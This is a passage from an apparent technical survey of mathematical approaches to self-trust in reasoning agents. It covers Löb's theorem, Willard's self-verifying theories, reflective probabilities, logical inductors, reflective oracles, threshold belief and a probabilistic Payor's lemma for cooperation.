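Classical theories of truth can have the same defect. Vann McGee proved in 1985 that a broad family of them is ω-inconsistent, and *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017) derives this from Löb's theorem. The derivation uses a predicate that applies to a sentence if the sentence stays true however many times one puts "it is true that" in front of it.

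The Łukasiewicz theory becomes outright inconsistent if we also assume that truth commutes with the connectives and that induction applies to formulas containing the truth predicate. *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field* (Smith 2010) attributes this result to Hájek and his co-authors. The result is a serious problem for self-trust, because the obvious way for an agent to show that all its theorems are true needs this kind of induction. The agent would check that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, and then use induction on the length of proofs to conclude that every theorem is true. It could avoid the inconsistency by excluding formulas with the truth predicate from induction, but it would lose this argument for its own soundness.

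Contraction can also return through other principles. Vyacheslav Grishin showed that a set theory in which every condition defines a set is consistent without contraction. But the theory proves contraction if one adds the principle that sets with the same members are identical. *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models* (2020) finds that a later contraction-free theory of truth is inconsistent under one treatment of quantifiers. Adding another copy of a sentence to an infinite sequence of copies changes nothing, which restores something like contraction.

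The philosopher Hartry Field proved that the infinite-valued approach works without quantifiers, but an agent needs quantifiers to state general claims about its successors. *Infinitesimally False*, an online post, tries to repair the approach by keeping quantifiers and adding truth values infinitesimally close to 0 and 1. It lets n range only up to some infinite number N, so Restall's paradoxical sentence can take the value 1 − 1/(N + 1), just below 1. The post acknowledges that this may only produce a hierarchy of theories, each able to express truth for smaller ones but not for itself. One of its authors hopes a successful theory might help people interpret AI systems as capable as themselves, which Tarski's theorem seems to make difficult.

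### Copying a sentence and reusing an assumption

Giving up contraction does not remove self-reference. F. William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem explains what self-reference requires. Let F(a, b) be a function of two arguments from a set A, with values in a set C, and let σ be any function from C to C. Suppose that some a₀ in A represents the function σ(F(a, a)), in the sense that F(a₀, a) = σ(F(a, a)) for every a. Putting a₀ for a gives

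F(a₀, a₀) = σ(F(a₀, a₀)),

so F(a₀, a₀) is a fixed point of σ. Gödel's first theorem, Tarski's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem are all special cases of this argument or its contrapositive. If σ has no fixed point, as when it exchanges "true" and "false", then no a₀ can represent the function.

The proof has to copy a to form F(a, a). Roberts, in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, shows that copying is the only structural rule it needs. It doesn't need weakening (discarding an argument) or exchange (reordering arguments), and the grouping of arguments doesn't matter either. In one of Roberts's examples, the only functions allowed are those that take each value finitely many times. This allows copying a number into a pair but not discarding half of a pair, and the diagonal argument still works.

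The fixed-point lemma doesn't need contraction, the rule that lets a proof use an assumption more than once, although Lawvere's theorem might suggest that it does. The lemma only needs to copy the codes of formulas. PA in Łukasiewicz logic can put the code of a formula into that formula as freely as classical PA can, so it still has a liar sentence. Likewise, an agent that can copy its own source code can still refer to itself, whatever rules its logic has for assumptions.

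### Löb's theorem in weak arithmetic

PA is much stronger than Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires. Löb's conditions already hold for a standard provability predicate in S¹₂, a weak theory that corresponds closely to polynomial-time computation. Axiom 4 is usually derived from the principle that φ → □φ for every existential φ. Visser notes that it is unknown whether S¹₂ proves this principle, but Löb's theorem needs only 4 itself. Löb's theorem therefore still applies to an agent that restricts its arithmetic to feasible calculations.

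Robinson's Q, which has no induction, is weaker still and poorly suited to reasoning about joining proofs together. A. Bezboruah and John Shepherdson nevertheless proved the second incompleteness theorem for Q in 1976, and Pavel Pudlák gave a more general argument in 1985. His argument uses a cut, a smaller class of numbers, definable in Q, that contains 0 and is closed under successor. Q can prove that the numbers in a suitable cut obey enough additional laws to support the usual reasoning about proofs, without proving that every number belongs to the cut.

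Willard's *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) states a still more general version, based on work by Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others. It covers theories that prove every number has a successor but treat addition and multiplication only as relations. Such a theory can state that x + y = z and has the usual laws for these relations, but it need not prove that every x and y have a sum. It still cannot prove its own consistency if it uses ordinary proofs with modus ponens.

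### Theories that prove their own consistency

Willard has constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Each has an axiom stating that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the other axioms together with this one. The fixed-point lemma supplies such a sentence for any theory with enough arithmetic, but adding it to PA would make PA inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem. Willard's theories avoid this by not proving that certain operations are total (always have a result).

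| Operations that the theory proves total | Own consistency that some such theories prove |
|---|---|
| None | Consistency for ordinary proofs with modus ponens |
| Successor and addition | Consistency for tableau proofs |
| Successor, addition and multiplication | Neither |

A tableau proof starts from the assumption that a sentence is false and breaks that assumption into simpler parts until every case contains a contradiction. It cannot use modus ponens, so it cannot prove a lemma once and then apply it. Any ordinary proof has a tableau counterpart, but the counterpart may be enormously longer, and a weak theory may be unable to prove that it exists. Such a theory can therefore prove that no tableau proof leads to a contradiction but not prove the same for ordinary proofs.

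Multiplication matters partly because, in the coding that Visser uses, joining two proofs produces a code about as large as the product of their codes. A theory that does not prove that multiplication is total may therefore be unable to prove that any two proofs can be joined, and K usually relies on joining proofs.

Small changes to a system's arithmetic or logic can stop it from verifying itself. Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that self-verification is compatible with a form of floating-point multiplication, but not with ordinary multiplication as a total function. One system also allows modus ponens for logically simple sentences, but can no longer verify itself if the rule is extended to sentences with one more alternation of quantifiers.

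These theories can still prove versions of all PA's theorems of the form "every number has property P", where P is checkable. They can also check any particular product, because they can define "x times y is z" using division. However, the theories in the table's second row cannot prove that every x and y have a product. An agent using one of them could verify that 12 items at £12 each cost £144, but could not prove that every combination of price and quantity has a total cost.

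These theories also lack short proofs that very large numbers exist. Starting from 2, a theory with multiplication reaches 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ by squaring 100 times. With addition alone, it would have to double about 2¹⁰⁰ times. Willard argues that engineering does not need such numbers. This is convincing for measurements and budgets, but less so for reasoning about policies. If an agent's situation has 100 yes-or-no features, a table with one yes-or-no choice for each possible situation has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so the number that encodes the table is about 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. The agent might want to prove that a best table exists, even though it would never write one out.

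The theories in the first row verify a stronger kind of consistency, but they cannot prove that every number has a successor. An agent using one of them could not prove that each generation in a line of successors has a next one, so it could not state its guarantee for an endless line in the usual way.

A proof of consistency also does not give these agents the trust in proofs of "every number has property P" that it would give an agent using PA. That trust relies on turning any counterexample into a calculation that refutes the statement. But the number that encodes that calculation can be far larger than the counterexample, and Willard's theories may be unable to prove that so large a number exists. An agent could then prove "my theory is consistent" and still be unable to infer "my successor never enters a bad state" from "my theory proves that my successor never enters a bad state".

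## Probabilities that describe themselves

An agent can also keep classical logic and ordinary arithmetic but give up certainty. It assigns each sentence φ a probability Pr(φ), and its language has a symbol for Pr, so it can reason about its own probabilities. The fixed-point lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to Pr(G) < 0.5, a probabilistic version of the liar sentence. The agent can avoid a contradiction if it is very slightly unsure what its own probabilities are.

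### A reflection principle with open intervals

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed such a system around the time of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, starts from a consistent theory T and requires Pr to be coherent. This means that one can assign weights to the models of T so that Pr(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Theorems then have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0. But as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* points out, a coherent agent can still be wrong about itself. It might give φ probability 1 and the sentence "Pr(φ) = 1" probability 0. The paper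 therefore adds a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

In words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The principle also covers sentences φ that mention Pr, and it would be easy to satisfy if it excluded them.

The principle determines the probability of G:

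1. Suppose Pr(G) < 0.5. Then the agent is certain that Pr(G) < 0.5, so it is certain of G, and Pr(G) = 1.
2. Suppose Pr(G) > 0.5. Then the agent is certain that Pr(G) > 0.5, so it is certain that G is false, and Pr(G) = 0.
3. Both suppositions contradict themselves, so Pr(G) = 0.5.

The agent is now certain that Pr(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every narrower open interval around 0.5. But it gives probability 0.5 to "Pr(G) < 0.5", because that sentence is equivalent to G. If the principle covered closed intervals, taking a = b = 0.5 would make the agent certain that Pr(G) is exactly 0.5, and hence that G is false, which contradicts step 3.

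The converse of the principle also fails. Let G₁ be equivalent to Pr(G₁) < 1. If Pr(G₁) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this, and therefore of G₁, which is a contradiction. So Pr(G₁) = 1, and the agent is certain of the false statement that Pr(G₁) < 1. Such errors are always infinitesimal. If the agent gives any positive probability to a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b, then Pr(φ) lies in that closed interval, because otherwise the reflection principle would make the agent certain that it does not.

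The agent's probabilities have a drawback similar to the ω-inconsistency of some theories of truth. For each number n, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is within 1/n of 0.5. Yet it gives probability at most 0.5 to the claim that this holds for every n, because that claim implies that Pr(G) is exactly 0.5, which would make G false. Half the probability must therefore go to models in which Pr(G) is below 0.5 by less than 1/n for every ordinary n, and such models contain numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* traces this to countable additivity, the rule that lets one combine infinitely many certainties about separate values of n.

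### Why such probabilities exist

The existence proof looks for a Pr that correctly describes itself.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent probability assignments for the extended language that give T probability 1. A is compact, and it is convex because any weighted average of two members is also a member.
2. For each Q in A, let f(Q) be the set of members of A that describe Q correctly. That is, whenever a < Q(φ) < b, they give probability 1 to "a < Pr(φ) < b". This set is convex, and it is not empty, because one can take a model of T and let the symbol Pr stand for Q.
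3. Suppose Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and R₁, R₂, … approach R, where each Rᵢ is in f(Qᵢ). If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qᵢ(φ) < b from some i onward. From there on Rᵢ gives "a < Pr(φ) < b" probability 1, so R does too. Hence R is in f(Q).
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem now applies, and it gives a Pr that is in f(Pr). This Pr satisfies the reflection principle.

Step 3 needs open intervals. With closed intervals, Q(φ) could equal a while every Qᵢ(φ) is below a, and the Rᵢ would not have to assign positive probability to the statement about Q.

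### What the theorem does not give

The proof does not show how to compute Pr, and *Inductive Coherence* (2016) states that no computable assignment can be coherent. To see why, suppose a program computed Pr, and let R be another liar sentence, equivalent to "the program gives R a probability below 0.5". T can settle R by running the program. If the program's answer is below 0.5, then T proves R, and coherence requires a probability of 1. Otherwise T refutes R, and coherence requires a probability of 0.

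Under stricter conditions, the probabilities cannot even be defined in arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers conditions proposed by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, under which every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1. A formula that defined such probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. The reflective Pr does not meet these conditions, because it gives weight to models with non-standard numbers.

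The agent also cannot be certain of all the laws that its probabilities obey. Suppose it were certain of the reflection principle and of the law that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. It could then work out, as above, that Pr(G₁) = 1, and so would be certain that G₁ is false. Pr(G₁) would then be 0, but the principle requires it to be 1.

The reflection principle doesn't settle the probabilities of some self-referential sentences. For example, if H is equivalent to Pr(H) > 0.5, the principle allows H to have probability 0, 0.5 or 1. By contrast, Löb's theorem shows that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem for sentences like H. Without such a version, a program that cooperates when it assigns a probability above 50% to its exact copy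 cooperating might either cooperate or defect.

An agent whose probabilities satisfy the reflection principle can also make bad decisions. In an example from the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 0.1" has probability 0.1. One action yields 10 if this sentence is false and 0 otherwise, so its expected value should be 9. A second action yields 5. The agent may be certain that it will choose the second action. To evaluate the first, it must then suppose something that has probability 0, and the reflection principle does not constrain its beliefs under that supposition. It can therefore believe that the sentence would probably be true if it chose the first action, and so choose the second.

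Yudkowsky's post says that the result does not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a computable version of the result and a worked example of an agent that uses that version to modify itself.

### The missing ingredient of Löb's proof

To compare probability with provability, let □φ mean that φ has probability 1. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb study a theory of arithmetic with a probability predicate that can apply to sentences about itself. The theory has fixed points, classical logic and the rule Nec. K holds because the theory proves that if φ→ψ has probability 1, then ψ is at least as probable as φ.

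The theory also proves ¬□⊥, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1. The condition it lacks is therefore axiom 4, as with a Rosser predicate that satisfies K, and Cieśliński and colleagues show that adding axiom 4 makes the theory inconsistent. Axiom 4 fails for the reflective Pr because G₁ has probability 1, but the sentence "G₁ has probability 1" has probability 0.

Introspection about uncertainty also fails, since the theory becomes inconsistent if we add either the principle that the agent is certain φ has probability below 1 whenever it does, or the converse of that principle. But the converse of axiom 4, □□φ → □φ, is consistent with the theory. *How to express self-referential probability* takes a different approach, giving some self-referential sentences a range of probabilities and using a truth predicate to state introspection.

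An agent of this kind becomes certain of each theorem it proves, but it cannot prove in general that it will. No consistent extension of the theory can prove, for every φ, that if φ is provable in the extension, then φ has probability 1. If one could, it would prove this for φ = ⊥. Since it also proves that ⊥ has probability 0, it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

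### Logical induction

A FairBot only distinguishes statements it has proved within its limit from those it has not. *Math for AI safety* presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that have been neither proved nor disproved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable procedure that revises its probabilities every day while a slower process produces theorems of T. The probabilities need not be coherent on any given day, but they converge to coherent ones.

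The procedure treats probabilities as market prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Traders are programs that compute each day's trades in time that grows at most polynomially with the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains do not, judged by the truth assignments consistent with the theorems found so far. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day for unlimited profit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

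Orders must vary continuously with prices, again because of the liar. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price would profit whatever the price was. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must trade nothing at some price in between. The construction uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the traders can gain almost nothing. If there is one such sentence for each day, the sentence's price on its own day approaches 50 cents as the days go on. Continuity plays a similar role in Łukasiewicz logic. *Infinitesimally False* acknowledges that this logic cannot handle a connective that tests whether a sentence has exactly the value 0.

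A logical inductor learns about its own current prices, but only to within a margin. This holds for any sequence of sentences that a program can generate quickly. If the price of the nth sentence on day n is inside an interval by more than a small margin, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that the price is inside. If the price is outside by more than the margin, that probability is close to 0. Both the margin and the error shrink to zero over time. This is a computable counterpart of the reflection principle, and like that principle it does not give axiom 4, because it guarantees nothing at the boundary itself.

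### Trusting one's later beliefs

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors compares beliefs on day n with beliefs on a later day f(n). Let φₙ be the nth sentence of a quickly generated sequence, and let pₙ be a probability. Define Iₙ as follows:

- Iₙ is 0 if the later probability of φₙ is at most pₙ.
- Iₙ is 1 if the later probability exceeds pₙ by at least a chosen margin δₙ.
- In between, Iₙ rises steadily from 0 to 1.

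Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) ≥ pₙ · Eₙ(Iₙ) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ tends to zero. Ignoring the smoothing and the error, one can divide by Eₙ(Iₙ) and read the result as a conditional probability. If the inductor learned that it would later consider φₙ more than 95% likely, it would now consider φₙ at least 95% likely.

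The theorem would be false without the smoothing. Let φₙ be equivalent to "my probability for φₙ on day f(n) is below 0.5". If that later probability is at least 0.5, φₙ is false, so its conditional probability should be 0. The smoothed version avoids this case because the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5. With pₙ = 0.49 and δₙ = 0.005, Iₙ is 1 whether the later probability ends up just above or just below 0.5. The inequality then requires only that φₙ have a probability of about 0.49 or more, which holds because its probability is about 0.5.

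The error term limits what an agent can do with the theorem. Dividing by Eₙ(Iₙ) also divides the error, so the conditional reading is informative only if Eₙ(Iₙ) does not tend to zero. If the agent thinks it less and less likely that it will ever become confident in φₙ, the inequality may hold even if that confidence would be unreliable. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that the bounds on the speed of convergence are poor, so an agent cannot tell from the theorem when it can start relying on it for a single, irreversible decision. The theorem also concerns later prices from the same procedure, and extending it to a successor that forms its beliefs differently would need a further argument.

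Logical inductors also gain limited confidence in T's consistency. For any computable function f, the probability on day n that T has no proof of ⊥ with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The probability can approach 1 in the same way for a consistent theory stronger than T. But the limiting probability that T is consistent is strictly between 0 and 1, as it is for every sentence that T neither proves nor refutes.

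When □ means provability in T, Löb's theorem therefore still limits certainty, and everything its proof needs is available. If T does not prove φ, the inductor can give □φ → φ a high probability, but that probability converges to a value below 1.

### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles apply a similar idea to programs that make random choices. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions programs cannot answer for themselves. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. If the program always halts, the oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

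Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would never output 1. If it were below ½, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly ½, so the oracle has to answer with a fair coin flip. A program can estimate its own probabilities to any precision by asking about one threshold after another, but it cannot determine them exactly, so it cannot create a contradiction by acting against them.

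According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Benja Fallenstein and co-authors proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and Jan Leike and co-authors showed in 2016 that some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities. One may never know how close the current guess is.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to address a problem about players who use Bayesian reasoning to learn each other's strategies. Each player should give some probability to the strategy that the others actually use. But if the others are also reasoning optimally, their strategies depend on their beliefs about that player, so it is hard to find a class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that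 class.

The class of all strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle solves this problem, and it includes every ordinary computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues show that in a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. For games whose rules the players do not know, Wyeth and colleagues construct limit-computable strategies that become approximate best responses with probability approaching 1. These strategies repeatedly choose a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true.

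All the players use the same oracle, which helps coordinate them. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above ½, and then output the oracle's answer. Such a program can consistently output 1 with probability 0, ½ or 1, depending on the oracle. Two agents with different oracles could therefore each have consistent beliefs and still disagree about the program.

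The same methods apply to an agent's predictions about itself. Self-AIXI is an idealised agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Its designers did not prove that its self-model gives enough weight to the strategy it follows. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solve this problem with reflective oracles. The second paper also introduces a variant called the reflective universal inductor.

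*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (November 2026) applied these oracles to an idealised method for predicting sequences from all the programs that might generate them. Some of these programs never produce a next symbol, so the probabilities of their possible outputs sum to less than 1. The oracle's answers determine how to distribute the missing probability.

### Three kinds of self-trust

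| | Reflective probabilities | Logical inductor | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can know about itself | Every open interval that contains its probability for φ | Its current prices, and that its later confidence is evidence for φ | Whether a program's output probability is above or below p |
| Where this is inexact | At the exact value | Near thresholds, and by an error that vanishes in the limit | At p, where the answer may be random |
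| Can a program compute it? | No | Yes | Only in the limit |

Reflective probabilities and reflective oracles give an agent accurate beliefs about its own beliefs or behaviour, but not necessarily about anything else. An agent could know its probability for "this action is safe" to any precision even if the action is dangerous. The logical inductor comes closer to what the reflection schema offers, because its theorem connects later confidence in a statement with the statement itself. But the theorem supports only a high probability that an action is safe, up to an error that the agent may be unable to bound on the day it has to act.

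## Belief as probability above a threshold

An agent with probabilistic beliefs has to decide which are strong enough to act on. One simple policy, called threshold belief, is to pick a number c between 0 and 1 and count φ as believed when its probability is greater than c, so □φ means Pr(φ) > c. According to *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025), the philosopher Richard Foley named the underlying idea the Lockean thesis. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) interprets c as a betting threshold. If c is 0.9, an agent that believes φ expects to profit from paying $9 for a ticket that is worth $10 if φ is true.

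### Which laws hold

Abram Demski proposed two axioms for a theory T that can reason about its own probabilities:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Pr(φ) = 1.
- If T ⊢ φ → ψ, then T ⊢ Pr(φ) ≤ Pr(ψ).

The first gives Nec, because 1 is greater than c. The second gives RM, because ψ must be above the threshold whenever φ is. An agent could satisfy both by giving every sentence probability 1, so Demski also considered two further axioms:

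- If T ⊢ ¬φ, then T ⊢ Pr(φ) = 0.
- T ⊢ Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) = Pr(φ ∧ ψ) + Pr(φ ∨ ψ). This is additivity.

With all four axioms, threshold belief behaves as follows.

| Law | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nec | Yes | Theorems have probability 1 |
| RM | Yes | A consequence is at least as probable as its premise |
| Axiom P, ¬□⊥ | Yes | Contradictions have probability 0 |
| ¬(□φ ∧ □¬φ) | If c is at least ½ | The two probabilities sum to 1 |
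| K | No | Combining beliefs can lose probability |
| 4 | Not if c is at least ½ | It conflicts with the law in the fourth row |

The conflict in the last row is a version of Gödel's second theorem. Given Nec, RM and 4, a consistent T cannot prove ¬(□G ∧ □¬G) for a sentence G equivalent to ¬□G. In van Eijck and Renne's models, agents are certain of what they believe, so 4 holds. This causes no conflict because those models contain no sentence like G.

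### Losing probability by combining beliefs

Suppose the agent believes φ and φ→ψ. If ψ is false, at least one of these two beliefs is false. Each has a probability of less than 1 − c of being false, so ψ has a probability of less than 2(1 − c) of being false. The agent can therefore conclude only that

Pr(ψ) > 2c − 1.

If c is 0.9, this guarantees a probability above 0.8, which is not enough for belief. If the agent also believes ψ→χ, it can conclude only that χ has a probability above 0.7. Each further step lowers the bound by 0.1, and after nine steps in total the agent knows only that the probability is above 0.

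In a lottery with 11 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91, of losing. If the threshold is below 10/11, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, but the conjunction of these beliefs has probability 0, so the agent does not believe it.

van Eijck and Renne show that K can fail for every threshold, using a race between three horses. For c = 0.9, let horse 2 have a 0.9 chance of winning and the others 0.05 each. "Horse 1 loses" and "if horse 1 loses, horse 2 wins" both have probability 0.95. "Horse 2 wins" has a probability of exactly 0.9, so the agent does not believe it.

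Some agents with threshold beliefs do believe everything that follows from their beliefs taken together. If horse 2 had a 0.95 chance of winning, the agent would believe exactly those statements about the winner that are true if horse 2 wins, and these are closed under logical consequence. But K does not hold in general for thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. *A vector logic for intensional formal semantics* (2026) notes that operators of the form "has a probability of at least θ" give a normal logic only when θ is 0 or 1. At 0 the agent believes everything, and at 1 it believes only what it is certain of.

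### Why Löb's theorem fails

The standard proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose ψ has a probability above 0.9. By RM, so does □ψ → φ. The proof then uses axiom 4 to infer that □ψ also has a probability above 0.9 (□□ψ), and K to infer that φ does too (□φ). But even if the first inference holds, the agent can conclude only that φ has a probability above 0.8. The proof needs φ to have a probability above 0.9 to apply the hypothesis □φ → φ, so it cannot continue.

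The theorem itself fails too, not just this proof, because T is consistent and proves ¬□⊥.

Demski's intuitive objection is to the internal form, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.05 and is sure that this is its probability. It is then sure that it does not believe it will rain, so it is sure of "if I believe it will rain, it will". The internal form would require it to believe that it will rain.

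For Demski, the failure of Löb's theorem has an advantage and a cost. It removes the Löbian obstacle to self-trust, but also the usual proof that two FairBots cooperate. The advantage has limits. By Montague's theorem, T still cannot contain □φ → φ for every φ, because it has Nec and fixed points. A natural probabilistic substitute also fails. It says that, given that the agent's probability for φ is a, the probability of φ is a. Cieśliński and colleagues show that this principle is inconsistent with their theory of self-referential probability:

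1. Let λ be equivalent to Pr(λ) < 1. Given that Pr(λ) = 1, λ is false, so its conditional probability is 0. The principle requires it to be 1.
2. The only way out is for "Pr(λ) = 1" to have probability 0, so that the conditional probability is undefined.
3. But "Pr(λ) = 1" is equivalent to ¬λ, so T proves Pr(λ) = 1. By Nec, "Pr(λ) = 1" then has probability 1, a contradiction.

### The probabilistic Payor lemma

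Payor's lemma needs only Nec and RM, so it holds for threshold belief: if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x. Since x implies □x → x, the second axiom gives

T ⊢ Pr(x) ≤ Pr(□x → x).

So T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), and by hypothesis T ⊢ □x → x. By the first axiom, □x → x has probability 1, so T ⊢ □(□x → x), and the hypothesis gives x.

The inequality involves no loss of probability, because the agent moves from one belief to a weaker one and never combines two uncertain beliefs.

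The two boxes in □(□x → x) may have different thresholds, as long as the inner one is at least as high as the outer one. The proof works with an inner threshold of 0.9 and an outer one of 0.6, because a probability above 0.9 is also above 0.6, but it fails if the two thresholds are swapped.

### Are the axioms consistent?

Demski left open whether the four axioms are consistent together. T's claims are about probabilities that also apply to those claims, so a sentence like the liar might cause a contradiction.

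Given the first three axioms, threshold belief obeys MNP, which is also the exact logic of one of Kogure and Kurahashi's Rosser predicates. The laws of MNP are therefore consistent with the fixed points of arithmetic. This answers only part of the question, because a Rosser predicate accepts or rejects sentences without assigning them probabilities. If acceptance counted as probability 1 and rejection as 0, an undecided sentence and its negation would both get 0, but additivity requires their probabilities to sum to 1.

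Additivity also implies laws that MNP lacks. If c is 0.9, an agent cannot believe ten sentences that T proves cannot all be true. At most nine of them can be true together, so their probabilities sum to at most 9, but believing all ten would require a sum above 9. The lottery shows that the agent can believe 11 such sentences, so the laws depend on c. Ignoring self-reference, van Eijck and Renne give a complete set of laws for c = ½. They credit this result to Wolfgang Lenzen and leave the problem open for higher thresholds.

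The theory of Cieśliński and colleagues answers Demski's question. It includes additivity and Nec and implies the other two axioms. They prove that it can be interpreted in the standard model of arithmetic, so all four axioms are consistent together. But their interpretation uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, and K holds for such probabilities.

A similar construction with intermediate probabilities shows that the axioms do not imply K, even with fixed points. It adds to arithmetic three sentences about which of three equally likely horses wins.

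1. Let Pr₀ give every sentence probability 0.
2. To find Prₙ₊₁(φ), read the symbol Pr in φ as Prₙ. Then take the fraction of the three outcomes in which φ is true. From Pr₁ onward, these probabilities are additive.
3. If φ is true in every outcome from some stage onward, then "Pr(φ) = 1" is true from the next stage onward. The second and third axioms hold for the same reason.
4. Every theorem is therefore true from some stage onward, so ⊥ is not a theorem.
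5. Let c be ½. From Pr₁ onward, the agent believes "horse 1 loses" and "if horse 1 loses, horse 2 wins", but not "horse 2 wins". So K is not a theorem either.

At each stage, the agent's beliefs about Pr describe the probabilities of the previous stage. The probability of a liar sentence can therefore switch between 0 and 1 forever. The construction shows that the axioms are consistent, but it does not provide an agent that describes its current probabilities correctly.

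### The lemma for reflective probabilities

The reflective probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors do describe their own values, up to an infinitesimal error. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Yudhister Kumar argues that Payor's Lemma holds for them. He assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when T proves it. To derive RM, he supposes that T ⊢ x → y and considers two cases. If Pr(x) > c, then Pr(y) > c, so by reflection the agent is certain of □y. If Pr(x) ≤ c, then □x is false, so □x → □y holds.

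Both parts have a problem. Demski objected that probability 1 does not imply provability. The sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 1" has probability 1, but it is neither provable nor true. The second case also leaves out the possibility that Pr(x) is exactly c. The implication is then true, but the agent may not be certain of it, because it cannot use reflection to determine which side of c an exact value lies on.

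One can avoid the first problem by asking what the agent is certain of instead of what T proves. Let r be the sentence □x → x, and suppose the agent is certain of Payor's premise, □r → x.

- **Pr(x) < c.** The agent is certain that □x is false, so it is certain of r. By reflection it is certain of □r, and hence of x. This contradicts Pr(x) < c.
- **Pr(x) > c.** Since x implies r, Pr(r) > c too. The agent is certain of □r, and hence of x.
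- **Pr(x) = c.** If Pr(r) were above c, the agent would again be certain of x, so Pr(r) = c. Since x implies r and the two are equally probable, the agent is certain that they have the same truth value. If x is false, then r is false, which requires □x to be true, while the premise requires □r to be false. The agent therefore gives probability 1 − c to the claim that Pr(x) is above c and Pr(r) is not.

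The lemma can thus fail only if the agent doubts that Pr(x) ≤ Pr(r), a law that its probabilities in fact obey. The reflection principle for x and r does not exclude such doubt, but a change to the existence proof does. Start from PA, and let the proof consider only coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every theorem of the theory with Demski's four axioms. Such assignments exist because that theory is consistent. If Q is one of them, reading the symbol Pr as Q makes all four axioms true, so some assignment in the restricted set describes Q correctly. The rest of the proof is unchanged. It yields reflective probabilities that are certain of each instance of the axioms, and the lemma holds for them. (The agent still cannot be certain of the reflection principle as well.)

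In a later note, Kumar called the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asked readers not to take it literally, but stood by some of its intuitions. This is fair, since the proof as written fails but its conclusion can be rescued.

### Cooperation with different thresholds

The lemma lets members of a group cooperate even if they require different degrees of confidence. Suppose three members have thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Let U be the sentence that all three cooperate, and let □U mean that every member gives U a probability above 0.9, the highest threshold. Each member cooperates if the probability it gives □U → U exceeds its own threshold. If □(□U → U) is true, all three members cooperate, so T ⊢ □(□U → U) → U. By the lemma, T ⊢ U.

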